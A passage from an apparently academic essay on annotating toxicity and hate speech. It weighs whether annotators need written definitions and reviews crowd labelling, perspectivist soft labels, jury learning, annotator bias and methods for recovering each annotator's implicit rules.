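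Other comparisons mostly favour crowds, with similar qualifications. *Content Analysis by the Crowd* compared crowdworkers' labels with conventional manual coding and found the crowd's labels reliable and valid, even for content that readers have to interpret. But its workers had coding instructions too, and changing the answer scale changed the results. *Coding Psychological Constructs in Text Using Mechanical Turk* (Tosti-Kharas and Conley, 2016) found crowdworkers comparable to expert raters, but it used categories that psychologists had already developed and validated. In *Sentiment analysis of political communication*, the average ratings of ten lay coders correlated at 0.82 with those of two experts on 200 sentences. However, Niemann-Lenz, Dittrich and Scheper (2023) found that four trained students produced more valid and more reliable labels than 150 crowdworkers, especially on tricky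 tasks.

These studies support using crowds, but not doing without a definition, because that would take a comparison between workers who have one and workers who don't. Budak and colleagues came close to this when they had 677 crowdworkers label 30 online posts as civil or uncivil. Some received the 572-word codebook, some practised on seven posts with feedback, some did both and some did neither. Even the last group saw a sentence describing each label, so the experiment compared different amounts of guidance.

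Workers with the least guidance agreed with the researchers' trained team on 67 percent of labels, compared with 73 percent for workers who had both the codebook and the practice. In simulations of majority votes, practice helped most and the codebook added little. This somewhat supports the case for intuition, since people seem to learn a concept better from examples than from a page of text. But the practice examples came with explanations based on the codebook, so this training still required a written codebook.

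Majority voting did little to improve the accuracy of labels from the workers with the least guidance. If each worker had a 67 percent chance of matching the trained team on every post, independently of the others, a majority vote of 31 workers would match the team about 98 percent of the time. In the simulations, accuracy peaked with five workers per post, and the largest groups were about as accurate as a single worker. On many posts, the workers must have tended to disagree with the team in the same way, so voting didn't cancel out their differences.

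A defender of intuition could reply that the workers weren't wrong, because "accuracy" here meant agreement with people trained on the researchers' codebook. Perhaps most people draw the line around incivility somewhere else. That is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it has to give up the argument from crowds, which uses agreement with trained coders as evidence that a crowd's labels are good. They would need another reason to prefer the crowd's line.

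### Ordinary speakers as the authority

One reason to let annotators judge by intuition is that "toxic", when applied to comments, is an everyday word, and dictionary writers find out what such words mean by looking at how people use them. If a committee of linguists defines "toxic" in a way that most speakers would reject, it has arguably defined a different concept, and a company that adopts its definition may mislead users about what it removes. On this view, annotators can't all be wrong about toxicity the way a crowd can be wrong about the weight of an ox.

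This argument conflicts with the argument from crowds over who should do the labelling. Benoit and colleagues say they don't care whether their workers represent any population, as long as different workers on average make the same judgements, because they want to estimate a true value rather than survey opinion. But if labels have authority because they record how a community uses a word, it matters a great deal whether the workers represent that community. Budak and colleagues cite research suggesting that agreeable people find vulgarity especially objectionable, so a pool with more of them could label incivility differently. The workers logged in to a crowdwork platform are not a representative sample of a forum's members, or of English speakers in general.

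Even a perfectly representative sample of speakers might be the wrong authority on what a word means. If most speakers see nothing wrong with calling disabled people inspirational, a majority vote will overrule the disabled people who object. Common usage also has less authority over terms that have a meaning in law or in a platform's published rules, such as "hate speech". The argument for intuition is strongest when a word has no official meaning and is used in a community whose own members do the labelling.

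### What the view needs

For a classifier to stand in for a definition, four things have to be true:

1. The annotators share roughly one concept.
2. They are the right people to ask, or represent them fairly.
3. Combining their labels preserves the concept.
4. The classifier extends it to new cases as they would.

Two people can both use the word "toxic", agree about every obvious insult, and still have different ideas of what makes a remark toxic. Experiments are needed to find out whether crowdworkers differ in this way. The answer also matters when choosing annotators, because a representative sample of a divided public will be divided too.

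Voting can fail even when every annotator is careful and consistent. Suppose three annotators each have a clear idea of toxicity:

| Type of remark | Ann | Ben | Cara | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing at nobody in particular | Toxic | Not toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| Personal insults | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Patronizing praise | Not toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |

Each annotator considers two of the three types toxic, but the majority label covers all three. The vote therefore produces a broader concept than any annotator holds, and every annotator would disagree with some of the removals made by a classifier trained on the majority labels.

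The classifier may also learn something other than what the annotators had in mind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied datasets for which crowdworkers had written sentences that followed from a given text, contradicted it or did neither. For a significant portion of the pairs, a program could identify the right label from the worker's sentence alone, without comparing it with the given text as the workers had. Negation, for example, was a strong clue to the label. Workers introduced these clues when they wrote the sentences, so datasets in which workers only label existing comments needn't contain the same ones.

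## The case for recording disagreement instead of settling it

Some people would describe a leopard as yellow and others would not. Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020), in *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?*, argue that both answers are valid, because people draw the line between yellow and brown in different places. Researchers who hold the third view think many labels work this way and treat them as survey answers. On this view, a toxicity dataset should record what share of people consider a comment toxic, and a classifier should predict that share. Annotators would need to share one concept of toxicity only if a single label had to stand in for a definition.

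### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reached this view by studying medical texts, where one might expect a right answer. They asked crowdworkers what relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Another sentence reported that, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents", and a literal reader could say the sentence states no relation between the terms. Aroyo and Welty took the split as evidence that the sentence was unclear.

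They turned this into a score by counting how many workers chose each relation for a sentence. The counts form a vector, and each relation's score is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the relation's own axis. Suppose four workers choose "treats" and three choose "prevents". The vector is (4, 3) and its length is 5, so "treats" scores 4/5 = 0.8 and "prevents" scores 3/5 = 0.6. A sentence's highest score measures its clarity, and a program is penalized less for misreading an unclear sentence than a clear one.

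Aroyo and Welty also argue that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality. The guidelines for one 2002 dataset required annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington because of a sentence about her leaving to escape the chaos there. This is a good objection to that rule, but a better rule would also have fixed the problem. Their claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" goes further than the argument needs, since a sentence can be unclear even if truth isn't relative.

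Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call the general approach perspectivism. In its weak form, a team collects many people's judgements but still reduces them to one label, while in the strong form it keeps all the labels through training and testing. Cabitza and colleagues report that when 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, none agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of them. In a study of emotion recognition, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average.

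The radiology result supports the weak form better than the strong one. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, so some of those experts must have been wrong. In an earlier paper with the same title, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) accept that keeping every label can make the data less reliable. They suggest first judging how far the task allows for different answers.

The view has since gained a lot of support. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe the third round of a competition for programs that learn from disagreement, and write that reconciling different interpretations is no longer tenable for many subjective tasks. *Whose Values?* (2025) makes the same case for labelling the personal values expressed in social media posts, a task it says has no single correct answer. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) go furthest, arguing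 in a review of research from 2020 to 2025 that the idea of "ground truth", or labels that developers assume to be correct, rests on a "positivistic fallacy" that treats human disagreement as technical noise.

In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) make a more careful case that is easier to defend. They argue that merging people's labels is a moral choice as well as a technical one, because it can erase minority views. But they also warn that the disagreement in a dataset may mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue.

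### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to be subjective, so that the dataset captures their different beliefs about the right label. Annotators might report, for example, whether they personally find a post hateful. Prescriptive annotation discourages subjectivity and has annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, such as by judging whether the post meets stated criteria for hate speech. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general and think the choice should depend on the dataset's purpose.

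In a prescriptive project, disagreement is a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the team should find out which. In a descriptive project, disagreement may be what the team wanted to find, so a low kappa is not evidence of bad work and at best measures how subjective the task is.

Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets in language processing are neither descriptive nor prescriptive, because their creators acknowledge subjectivity but don't manage it. Such a dataset neither records an interpretable range of beliefs nor applies a single belief consistently, so it has no clear use. They looked at only a selection of datasets, so "most" is their judgement rather than a count.

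The Wikipedia attack labels illustrate Röttger and colleagues' point, because the form neither asked for workers' own views nor gave them a rule to apply. If seven in ten workers called a comment an attack, that doesn't show that the comment broke a rule, or that 70 percent of any known group would agree, since the researchers knew little about the workers. Adding a short definition may not be enough to make such labels prescriptive. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, annotators given only a short definition tended to apply their personal views.

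A properly descriptive dataset defines what it measures, even though it leaves "toxic" undefined. "The share of this forum's members who would call this comment toxic" is a precise quantity, and an estimate of it can be checked by asking more members. This meets much of the demand for a definition, but only for claims about opinion. A company can use such data to report that 60 percent of its users would find a comment toxic, but that alone doesn't establish that the comment breaks its rules.

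### From votes to predictions

The simplest way to keep disagreement in the training data is to use soft labels. A soft label is the share of annotators who said yes. With five annotators, the two methods treat a comment like this:

| Votes for "toxic" | Label under majority vote | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.4 |

Besides hiding how close a vote was, majority voting gives opposite labels to two comments that differ by a single vote. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty. If q is the model's score for the comment with three votes, the usual penalty under majority vote is −ln q, which keeps shrinking as q approaches 1. With the soft label it is

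−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = 0.6. So the majority label pushes the model towards certainty and the soft label pushes it towards the actual split.

Training on proportions, known as soft labels, improved the Wikipedia team's models. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports that studies of how one passage relates to the next have also consistently found that soft labels have advantages over majority labels. But a soft label shows only how many people disagreed, not who they were, so two comments can both get 0.6 when completely different people objected to them.

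Keeping a separate output for each annotator preserves that information. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used a language model that converts each post into a list of numbers, and added a small output layer for each annotator. Each layer learns only from the posts its annotator labelled, while the language model learns from all the posts. For a new post, the system predicts each annotator's vote, and a developer can count the votes or examine the split.

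Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with at least three labels per post. They measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that falls if a model misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones. The model with separate outputs scored 59.5 at predicting the majority's answer, and one trained on majority labels scored 57.3. The researchers suggest the second model did worse because majority labels can be inconsistent even if each person is consistent. When different people label different posts, one majority may accept a phrase that another rejects.

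Results on six emotion-labelling tasks were mixed, partly because some annotators had labelled too few posts for the model to learn how they label. The predicted split between annotators was more reliably useful. On the Gab posts, its variance averaged 0.049 when the model was right and 0.170 when it was wrong (an even split has a variance of 0.25). A platform could use this to send contested posts to a human moderator, although the model also made some errors on posts where its predicted votes were nearly unanimous.

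More recent work tries to reduce the data needed from each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, an approach that outperformed both majority-vote training and one model per annotator. Predicting individuals is still hard. One dataset in Leonardelli and colleagues' competition contained 506 people's judgments of whether online replies were ironic. A baseline that always gave the most common answer was wrong 31.6 percent of the time. The winning program was wrong 28.9 percent of the time, and no other entry did significantly better than the baseline. All the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well programs would predict new annotators.

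### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used predictions about individuals to let a developer choose whose opinions count. The method has four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the annotator's identity and past ratings, and the groups the annotator belongs to.
2. The developer fills a jury, usually of 12, by specifying who should have each seat, such as a Black woman or a political conservative.
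3. The program randomly picks annotators who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the researchers' tests, and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

The developer can also vary the jury by subject, for example by giving women more seats when a comment is about women. Trying a different jury doesn't require relabeling the data.

Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for every annotator. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. People in the same group evidently differ a lot, so a jury with the right mix of groups may still not represent those groups'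 views. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites findings that such gains often come from learning individuals' habits rather than patterns that a demographic group shares.

### What a survey of annotators needs

A team that treats labels as survey answers has to say whom it is surveying. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. The crowdworkers who accepted a task are also a group, but few people would want to know what that group in particular thinks.

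The team also needs many annotators for each item. Röttger and colleagues say dozens, if not hundreds. Cabitza and colleagues recommend at least 12 for yes-or-no questions, while Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers settled at about 15. These numbers are for different purposes. Twelve people are enough for a clear majority to be statistically significant. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, 12 people would split 10 to 2 or wider only about 4 percent of the time, while five people would all agree about 6 percent of the time.

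Estimating a population's opinion takes more people. Suppose 40 percent of a forum's members would call a comment toxic. A random sample of five members would produce a majority for "toxic" about 32 percent of the time. With 100 members, the estimate would usually be within 10 percentage points of the true share. But collecting 100 ratings for each comment in Gordon and colleagues' dataset would take nearly 10.8 million ratings instead of about 538,000. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that surveyed 641 people about toxicity but covered only 15 posts. Models can reduce the number of ratings needed by using information from similar annotators, but this could obscure the differences between them.

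Finally, the team needs a way to tell a mistake from a difference of view. Researchers have tried several:

- **Comparing workers.** Aroyo and Welty treat a worker as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90 percent effective at finding such workers. But the only member of a minority group in the pool could look just the same.
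- **Looking for contradictions.** Sommerauer and colleagues asked several questions about each pair of a thing and a property. A worker who says that a property is both typical and unusual of the same thing has probably made a mistake, whatever everyone else says.
- **Asking for reasons.** For one of the competition's datasets, four annotators explained their labels and then judged whether each explanation was valid. This is slow, and the dataset has only 500 items.

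Asking people the same question twice also helps. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. So some of the disagreement between people may come from individuals who would have answered differently on another day. None of these checks would reliably catch someone who misunderstands the question the same way every time. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and ask when it is possible at all.

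### Research and moderation

Descriptive labels suit research on what people find offensive. A study in eight countries, cited by Röttger and colleagues, found that people differed greatly over how harmful sexually explicit language was, but people in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful. A majority vote across the whole sample would have hidden that contrast. A written definition would have defeated the study's purpose, which was to learn people's own opinions.

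A moderator has to decide whether a post stays up, and a distribution of opinions doesn't settle that. The comment with a soft label of 0.6 comes down if the threshold is 0.5 but stays up if it is 0.7. Separate outputs for each annotator leave the same problem, because someone still has to choose the voters and the rule for combining their votes. For Ann, Ben and Cara in the earlier example, a majority rule removes all three types of remark, while a rule requiring unanimity removes none.

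Choosing a jury therefore still involves choosing a definition. A moderator who picks jurors who object to patronizing praise has in effect decided that such praise is toxic. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries and analysed 16 of them. Using these juries instead of a standard classifier changed an average of 13.6 percent of decisions, especially on comments that annotators disagreed about. The two approaches also used different models, so the choice of jurors may not account for all of the difference.

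Gordon and colleagues reply that a standard classifier also has a jury, but one that nobody chose deliberately. In their dataset, that implicit jury was 74 percent White, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members. They want companies to publish the composition of their juries and let the public try out others. Users could then object that a group is missing, much as lawyers in a US court can when the other side removes jurors for impermissible reasons. This is an improvement on a majority vote among unknown workers.

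But publishing the jury shows whose opinions counted without showing what standard the jurors applied. Each juror rated comments by their own idea of toxicity, and nobody can question them about a new post because the program only predicts their votes. Someone whose post is removed can learn that seven of 12 predicted jurors objected, but not which rule to follow next time. Prescriptive guidelines at least give that person a text to read and dispute. Gordon and colleagues themselves warn that platforms might use juries to avoid taking a position on policy and to escape blame for their decisions.

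A company could use both kinds of annotation by first surveying its users to find out where they disagree, then writing a rule for annotators to apply. It would probably have to pay for two rounds of labelling because descriptive labels, as Röttger and colleagues point out, can't easily train a model to behave in one specified way.

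## Do annotators without a definition share one concept?

A classifier can stand in for a definition only if its annotators share roughly one concept. One way to check is to vary how much instruction annotators get and compare how often they agree. Röttger and colleagues did this with 60 UK crowdworkers, randomly assigned to three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

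### Agreement with and without guidelines

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition covered abusive posts that targeted a protected group, such as women, or people for belonging to one. Workers given this definition agreed with each other no better than workers who gave their own opinion, and both groups were split on much the same posts. Agreement among the opinions was 74 percent, but they leaned so heavily one way that chance alone would have produced about 67 percent.

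These posts were unusually hard because the researchers picked only ones that had split their original three annotators two to one. They also put equal numbers of men and women in each group because they expected this to increase disagreement. The kappa of 0.20 therefore measures agreement on borderline cases, not on comments in general. Röttger and colleagues note that when a dataset contains only clear hate and clear non-hate, annotators can agree very well even with minimal guidelines. So people seem to agree on the obvious cases but not on the rest.

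Workers with detailed guidelines reached an agreement of 0.78 on the same hard posts. Carelessness therefore can't explain most of the disagreement in the other groups, unless the guidelines also made people try harder. The other workers lacked a common rule. The rule in the guidelines was the researchers' own, and it may not match what anyone else means by "hateful". *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports a similar contrast on 400 tweets from the same collection, with moderate agreement when annotators had no criteria and near-perfect agreement between some pairs who had them.

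### Unreliable individuals, stable averages

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, studied German tweets about the refugee crisis. Six researchers first labelled the tweets, two per tweet. They knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their agreement was low (alpha = 0.38). The team then recruited 56 people to judge 20 of the tweets. Twenty-five of the recruits saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition and gave their personal opinion.

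| | With Twitter's definition | Without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Called the tweet hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Wanted Twitter to ban it | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference over banning was statistically significant. People without the definition often called a tweet hate speech but didn't want it banned. People with the definition answered the two questions differently only 18 times out of 500. Ross and colleagues took this as a sign that people in this group had brought their own opinions into line with the definition. A simpler explanation may be that the definition came from Twitter's rules on what users may not post, so anyone who decided that a tweet fitted it already knew that Twitter bans such tweets.

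The definition changed what people wanted done but didn't consistently make them agree. Across the three questions and both groups, alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites this result as evidence that agreement is often low even under detailed guidelines. But Twitter's definition was two sentences long, and Ross and colleagues concluded that annotators need more detailed instructions. Their result fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that a short definition does little to increase agreement.

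Ross and colleagues also calculated, for each tweet, the share of each group that called it hate speech. The two groups' shares had a correlation of 0.895, so the groups ranked the tweets in nearly the same order even though their members disagreed a great deal. This is the best evidence for the intuition view in either experiment. The researchers concluded that both groups were measuring the same underlying thing.

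Such a high correlation is compatible with such a low alpha. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use for tests with many questions, gives the correlation to expect between the averages of two groups of n people from the same pool:

r = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

Here α is roughly the correlation between two individuals. If it is 0.2, the formula gives:

| People in each group | Expected correlation between the averages |
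|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 28 | 0.88 |

Ross and colleagues' groups had 28 people on average, so averaging alone could produce a correlation close to theirs. But most of the 11 abuse datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed have three to five labels per post. With so few labels, a new set of workers would rank the posts quite differently.

A stable average also doesn't require a shared concept. Suppose 60 percent of people think that "the refugees will live off our money" is hate speech, and 40 percent think that only slurs and threats count. Any large random sample will split about 60 to 40 on that sentence, so the average will hardly change from one sample to the next, even though people disagree about what hate speech is.

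### A rule that nobody holds

When people are divided like this, a majority vote can flag more than any of them would, as it did for Ann, Ben and Cara. It can also let through the very thing that one of them objects to. Suppose Dina calls a comment toxic if it contains profanity, Eli if it contains a threat, and Fay if it attacks a social group. None of them cares about anything else. Three features can occur in eight combinations:

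| The comment contains | Who flags it | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nobody | Not toxic |
| Profanity | Dina | Not toxic |
| A threat | Eli | Not toxic |
| An attack on a group | Fay | Not toxic |
| Profanity and a threat | Dina, Eli | Toxic |
| Profanity and an attack on a group | Dina, Fay | Toxic |
| A threat and an attack on a group | Eli, Fay | Toxic |
| All three | Everyone | Toxic |

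The majority label is "toxic" whenever a comment has at least two of the features. None of the three annotators holds that rule. It excludes a politely worded death threat against one person, even though Eli thinks toxicity is about threats.

The usual checks could miss this. Each annotator agrees with the majority on six of the eight combinations. Dina differs only on profanity alone and on a threat combined with an attack on a group. If all eight are equally common, she matches the majority 75 percent of the time and looks like a competent worker who makes occasional mistakes. But she agrees with Eli on only four of the eight, which is no better than chance and gives a kappa of zero. Her agreement with the majority is higher because her own vote helps decide it. Any other panel with one annotator of each kind would produce the same majority labels, so the labels would be repeatable.

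Majority voting does less damage when annotators differ only in how strict they are. Suppose three annotators would rank comments in the same order, from mildest to worst, but start flagging at different points. The majority label then always matches the middle annotator's label, so the labels follow a rule that at least one person holds.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labeled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7 percent of the 15,383 training posts. For 405 of 950 disputed posts in the test set, annotators were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive", so they all found the post objectionable but disagreed about how bad it was. For the other 545, at least one annotator labeled the post normal, which could mean that annotators had either different thresholds or different ideas of what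 makes a post objectionable.

### What annotators know about the speaker

Annotators can also agree because they all lack the same information. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied labels for tweets in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans. Some words that are offensive when outsiders use them are harmless in these dialects. The researchers used software to estimate the dialect of each tweet from its words in two large datasets labelled by crowdworkers. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in one dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

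Classifiers trained on the labels reproduced the pattern. In the first dataset, the classifier flagged 46.3 percent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in English associated with white speakers. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found that all the classifiers tended to call tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates.

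A correlation doesn't show that the annotators were wrong. The first dataset's makers had gathered tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech list, which may have brought in different kinds of tweets from different dialects. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment that varied what annotators knew. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five new labels for each under three conditions, with different workers in each condition. One group saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

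| What workers saw | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The tweet and its dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The tweet and the author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the changes were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on what workers found offensive themselves. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) takes this to mean that part of the problem lies in the annotation, not the text. That seems right, and if most workers misread a tweet because they don't know who wrote it, adding workers won't help.

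But along with the dialect or race label, the experiment gave workers new instructions explaining that certain words are considered harmless in African American English, which is a small piece of a definition. The results don't show how much of the change came from that explanation and how much from the label. Sap and colleagues add that some workers may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about three quarters of the workers were white.

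### What annotators believe

People who have the same information can still judge it by different standards. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. The table shows how strongly beliefs correlated with ratings of offensiveness. A dash means the researchers found no significant correlation.

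| Annotator's belief | Anti-Black posts | African American English | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | – | 0.17 |
| Respect for tradition | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | – | 0.11 |

Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but the swearing as more offensive. A difference in strictness can't explain this, because a higher threshold for taking offence would have lowered both ratings. Traditionalists and believers in correct English showed the same pattern. So people give different weight to different features, as Dina, Eli and Fay do, though much less starkly. Most people found the anti-Black posts offensive, with an average rating of 3.59 out of 5 from white annotators and 3.85 from Black ones.

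*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* repeats two of the findings: people with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The first effect is much larger. Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were (a correlation of −0.57), but less than one percent for the posts in African American English (0.09). A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, again linked conservative politics to harsher ratings of African American English, but only weakly.

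Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate African American English more harshly than Black annotators did, but found no such difference. Röttger and colleagues nevertheless cite the two Sap papers as showing that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Given Sap and colleagues' result, explaining the dialect to all annotators might do more to correct the labels than changing the panel's racial make-up.

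It's also unclear how much these differences come from what people mean by "racist" or "offensive". The scale for racist beliefs includes denying that racial inequality exists. Two people who both define racism as hostility towards a race could disagree about the facts behind the post "I don't get government benefits just for being white", so that one reads it as a fair complaint and the other as a false insinuation about Black people. A written definition wouldn't settle that disagreement unless it also explained how to treat such insinuations.

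### Who labels what

Recent studies suggest that workers' age, sex and politics are poor predictors of their differences in belief. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of ratings for offensive, toxic or hateful language. It used a statistical model to test which features of the text, traits of the annotator, and combinations of these helped to explain the ratings. The model allowed for some annotators being stricter than others and some comments being worse than others.

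In the two datasets analysed whole, no trait had a clear effect by itself, but combinations did. In one, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the other, age affected ratings more among people with strong political views, and in opposite directions for liberals and conservatives.

For a third dataset, the researchers split the annotators at random into two halves with a similar demographic mix, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. In the fourth, the only annotator measures that mattered in every sample were whether a person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed, which are nearly the same question as the toxicity rating. The method is deliberately conservative, and adjusting for each person's overall strictness may hide some real effects of traits. Still, the results suggest that we shouldn't assume a pattern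 in one dataset will hold in the next.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for requests to chatbots. The researchers had 100 people rate the same 150 requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Raters saw one example for each end of the scale (a question about the weather and one about trafficking children) and used their own values for everything in between. The content of the requests explained 27.3 percent of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the model included combinations of traits. The researchers note that their design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation comes from differences between the requests.

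The direction of the political effect also varies. Liberals gave lower harm ratings in Li and colleagues' data but gave anti-Black posts higher ratings in Sap and colleagues' study. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, found that Republicans applied the label "hate speech" more often than other groups did, though the link between ideology and the label was weak (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). People's answers depend on which posts they see, so these results don't show that one side has a broader concept of hate speech.

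Annotators' traits may predict little about their labels because much of the difference lies between individuals. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) studies four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. One chose "neutral" more often than the others did, and another most often chose "contradiction". In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), members of a research team who gave each post a single toxicity label treated similar posts alike 91 percent of the time on average, but the team had only five people and drew no statistical conclusion. The research that Xu and Jurgens cite found much more inconsistency. Disagreement between annotators probably comes from both stable personal habits and chance.

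### Recovering the unstated rules

If an annotator does have a stable habit, someone with enough of that person's labels may be able to work out the rule behind it. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, built a program to do this. They chose not to ask annotators for their reasons, partly because of the cost and partly because psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The method has four steps:

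1. A language model lists words and phrases in the data that bear on safety. The researchers merge these into a fixed list of features, 483 in the first version.
2. Software marks which features each text contains, such as a mention of weapons, without judging whether the mention is harmful.
3. For each annotator, the program looks for a short rule that reproduces their labels, in a form such as "unsafe if it has feature A, or both B and C". Anything that the rule doesn't catch counts as safe.
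4. The researchers compare the rules to see what one annotator objects to and another doesn't.

The first test of the method used language models. A model was told to label texts as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and then as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The method identified this difference from the labels alone. For five language models without such instructions, the rules it produced correctly predicted between 71 and 83 percent of the labels.

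The researchers then turned to a dataset in which 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The users had tried to provoke harmful replies, and annotators had to judge only whether the chatbot's reply was safe. Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's rule with a rule fitted to the labels of safety experts. They found three habits that the experts didn't share:

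- **Judging the user.** Some annotators labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even if the reply was fine.
- **Objecting to evasion.** Some labelled a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- **Objecting to questions.** Some labelled a reply unsafe if it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues treat judging the user as a misunderstanding that clearer instructions could fix. They treat the objections to evasion and to questions as reasonable readings of a vague policy, which its writers would have to clarify. A low kappa wouldn't distinguish these three cases. The annotators filled gaps in their instructions with different rules, but the study doesn't show what people do with no instructions.

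The researchers also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and then changed the subject. Millennials tended to call the chatbot's response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Most groups had a rule that picked out some conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. A classifier trained on the overall majority's labels would not learn those objections. Some of these contrasts may be based on very few conversations, and Oesterling and colleagues warn against using them to predict what any individual thinks.

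A recovered rule only approximates the annotator's concept, because it can contain only features on the list and every feature can count only towards "unsafe". An annotator who objects to slurs except when they are quoted would be hard to represent unless the list had separate entries for using and quoting a slur. The researchers also acknowledge that the rules show what annotators disagree about but not why.

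The method also needs many labels from each person. Every annotator in the chatbot dataset rated all 350 conversations, but in the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used for their juries, each person rated about 31 comments on average, which is very little to infer a rule from.

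## What a classifier learns from the labels, and what its test score shows

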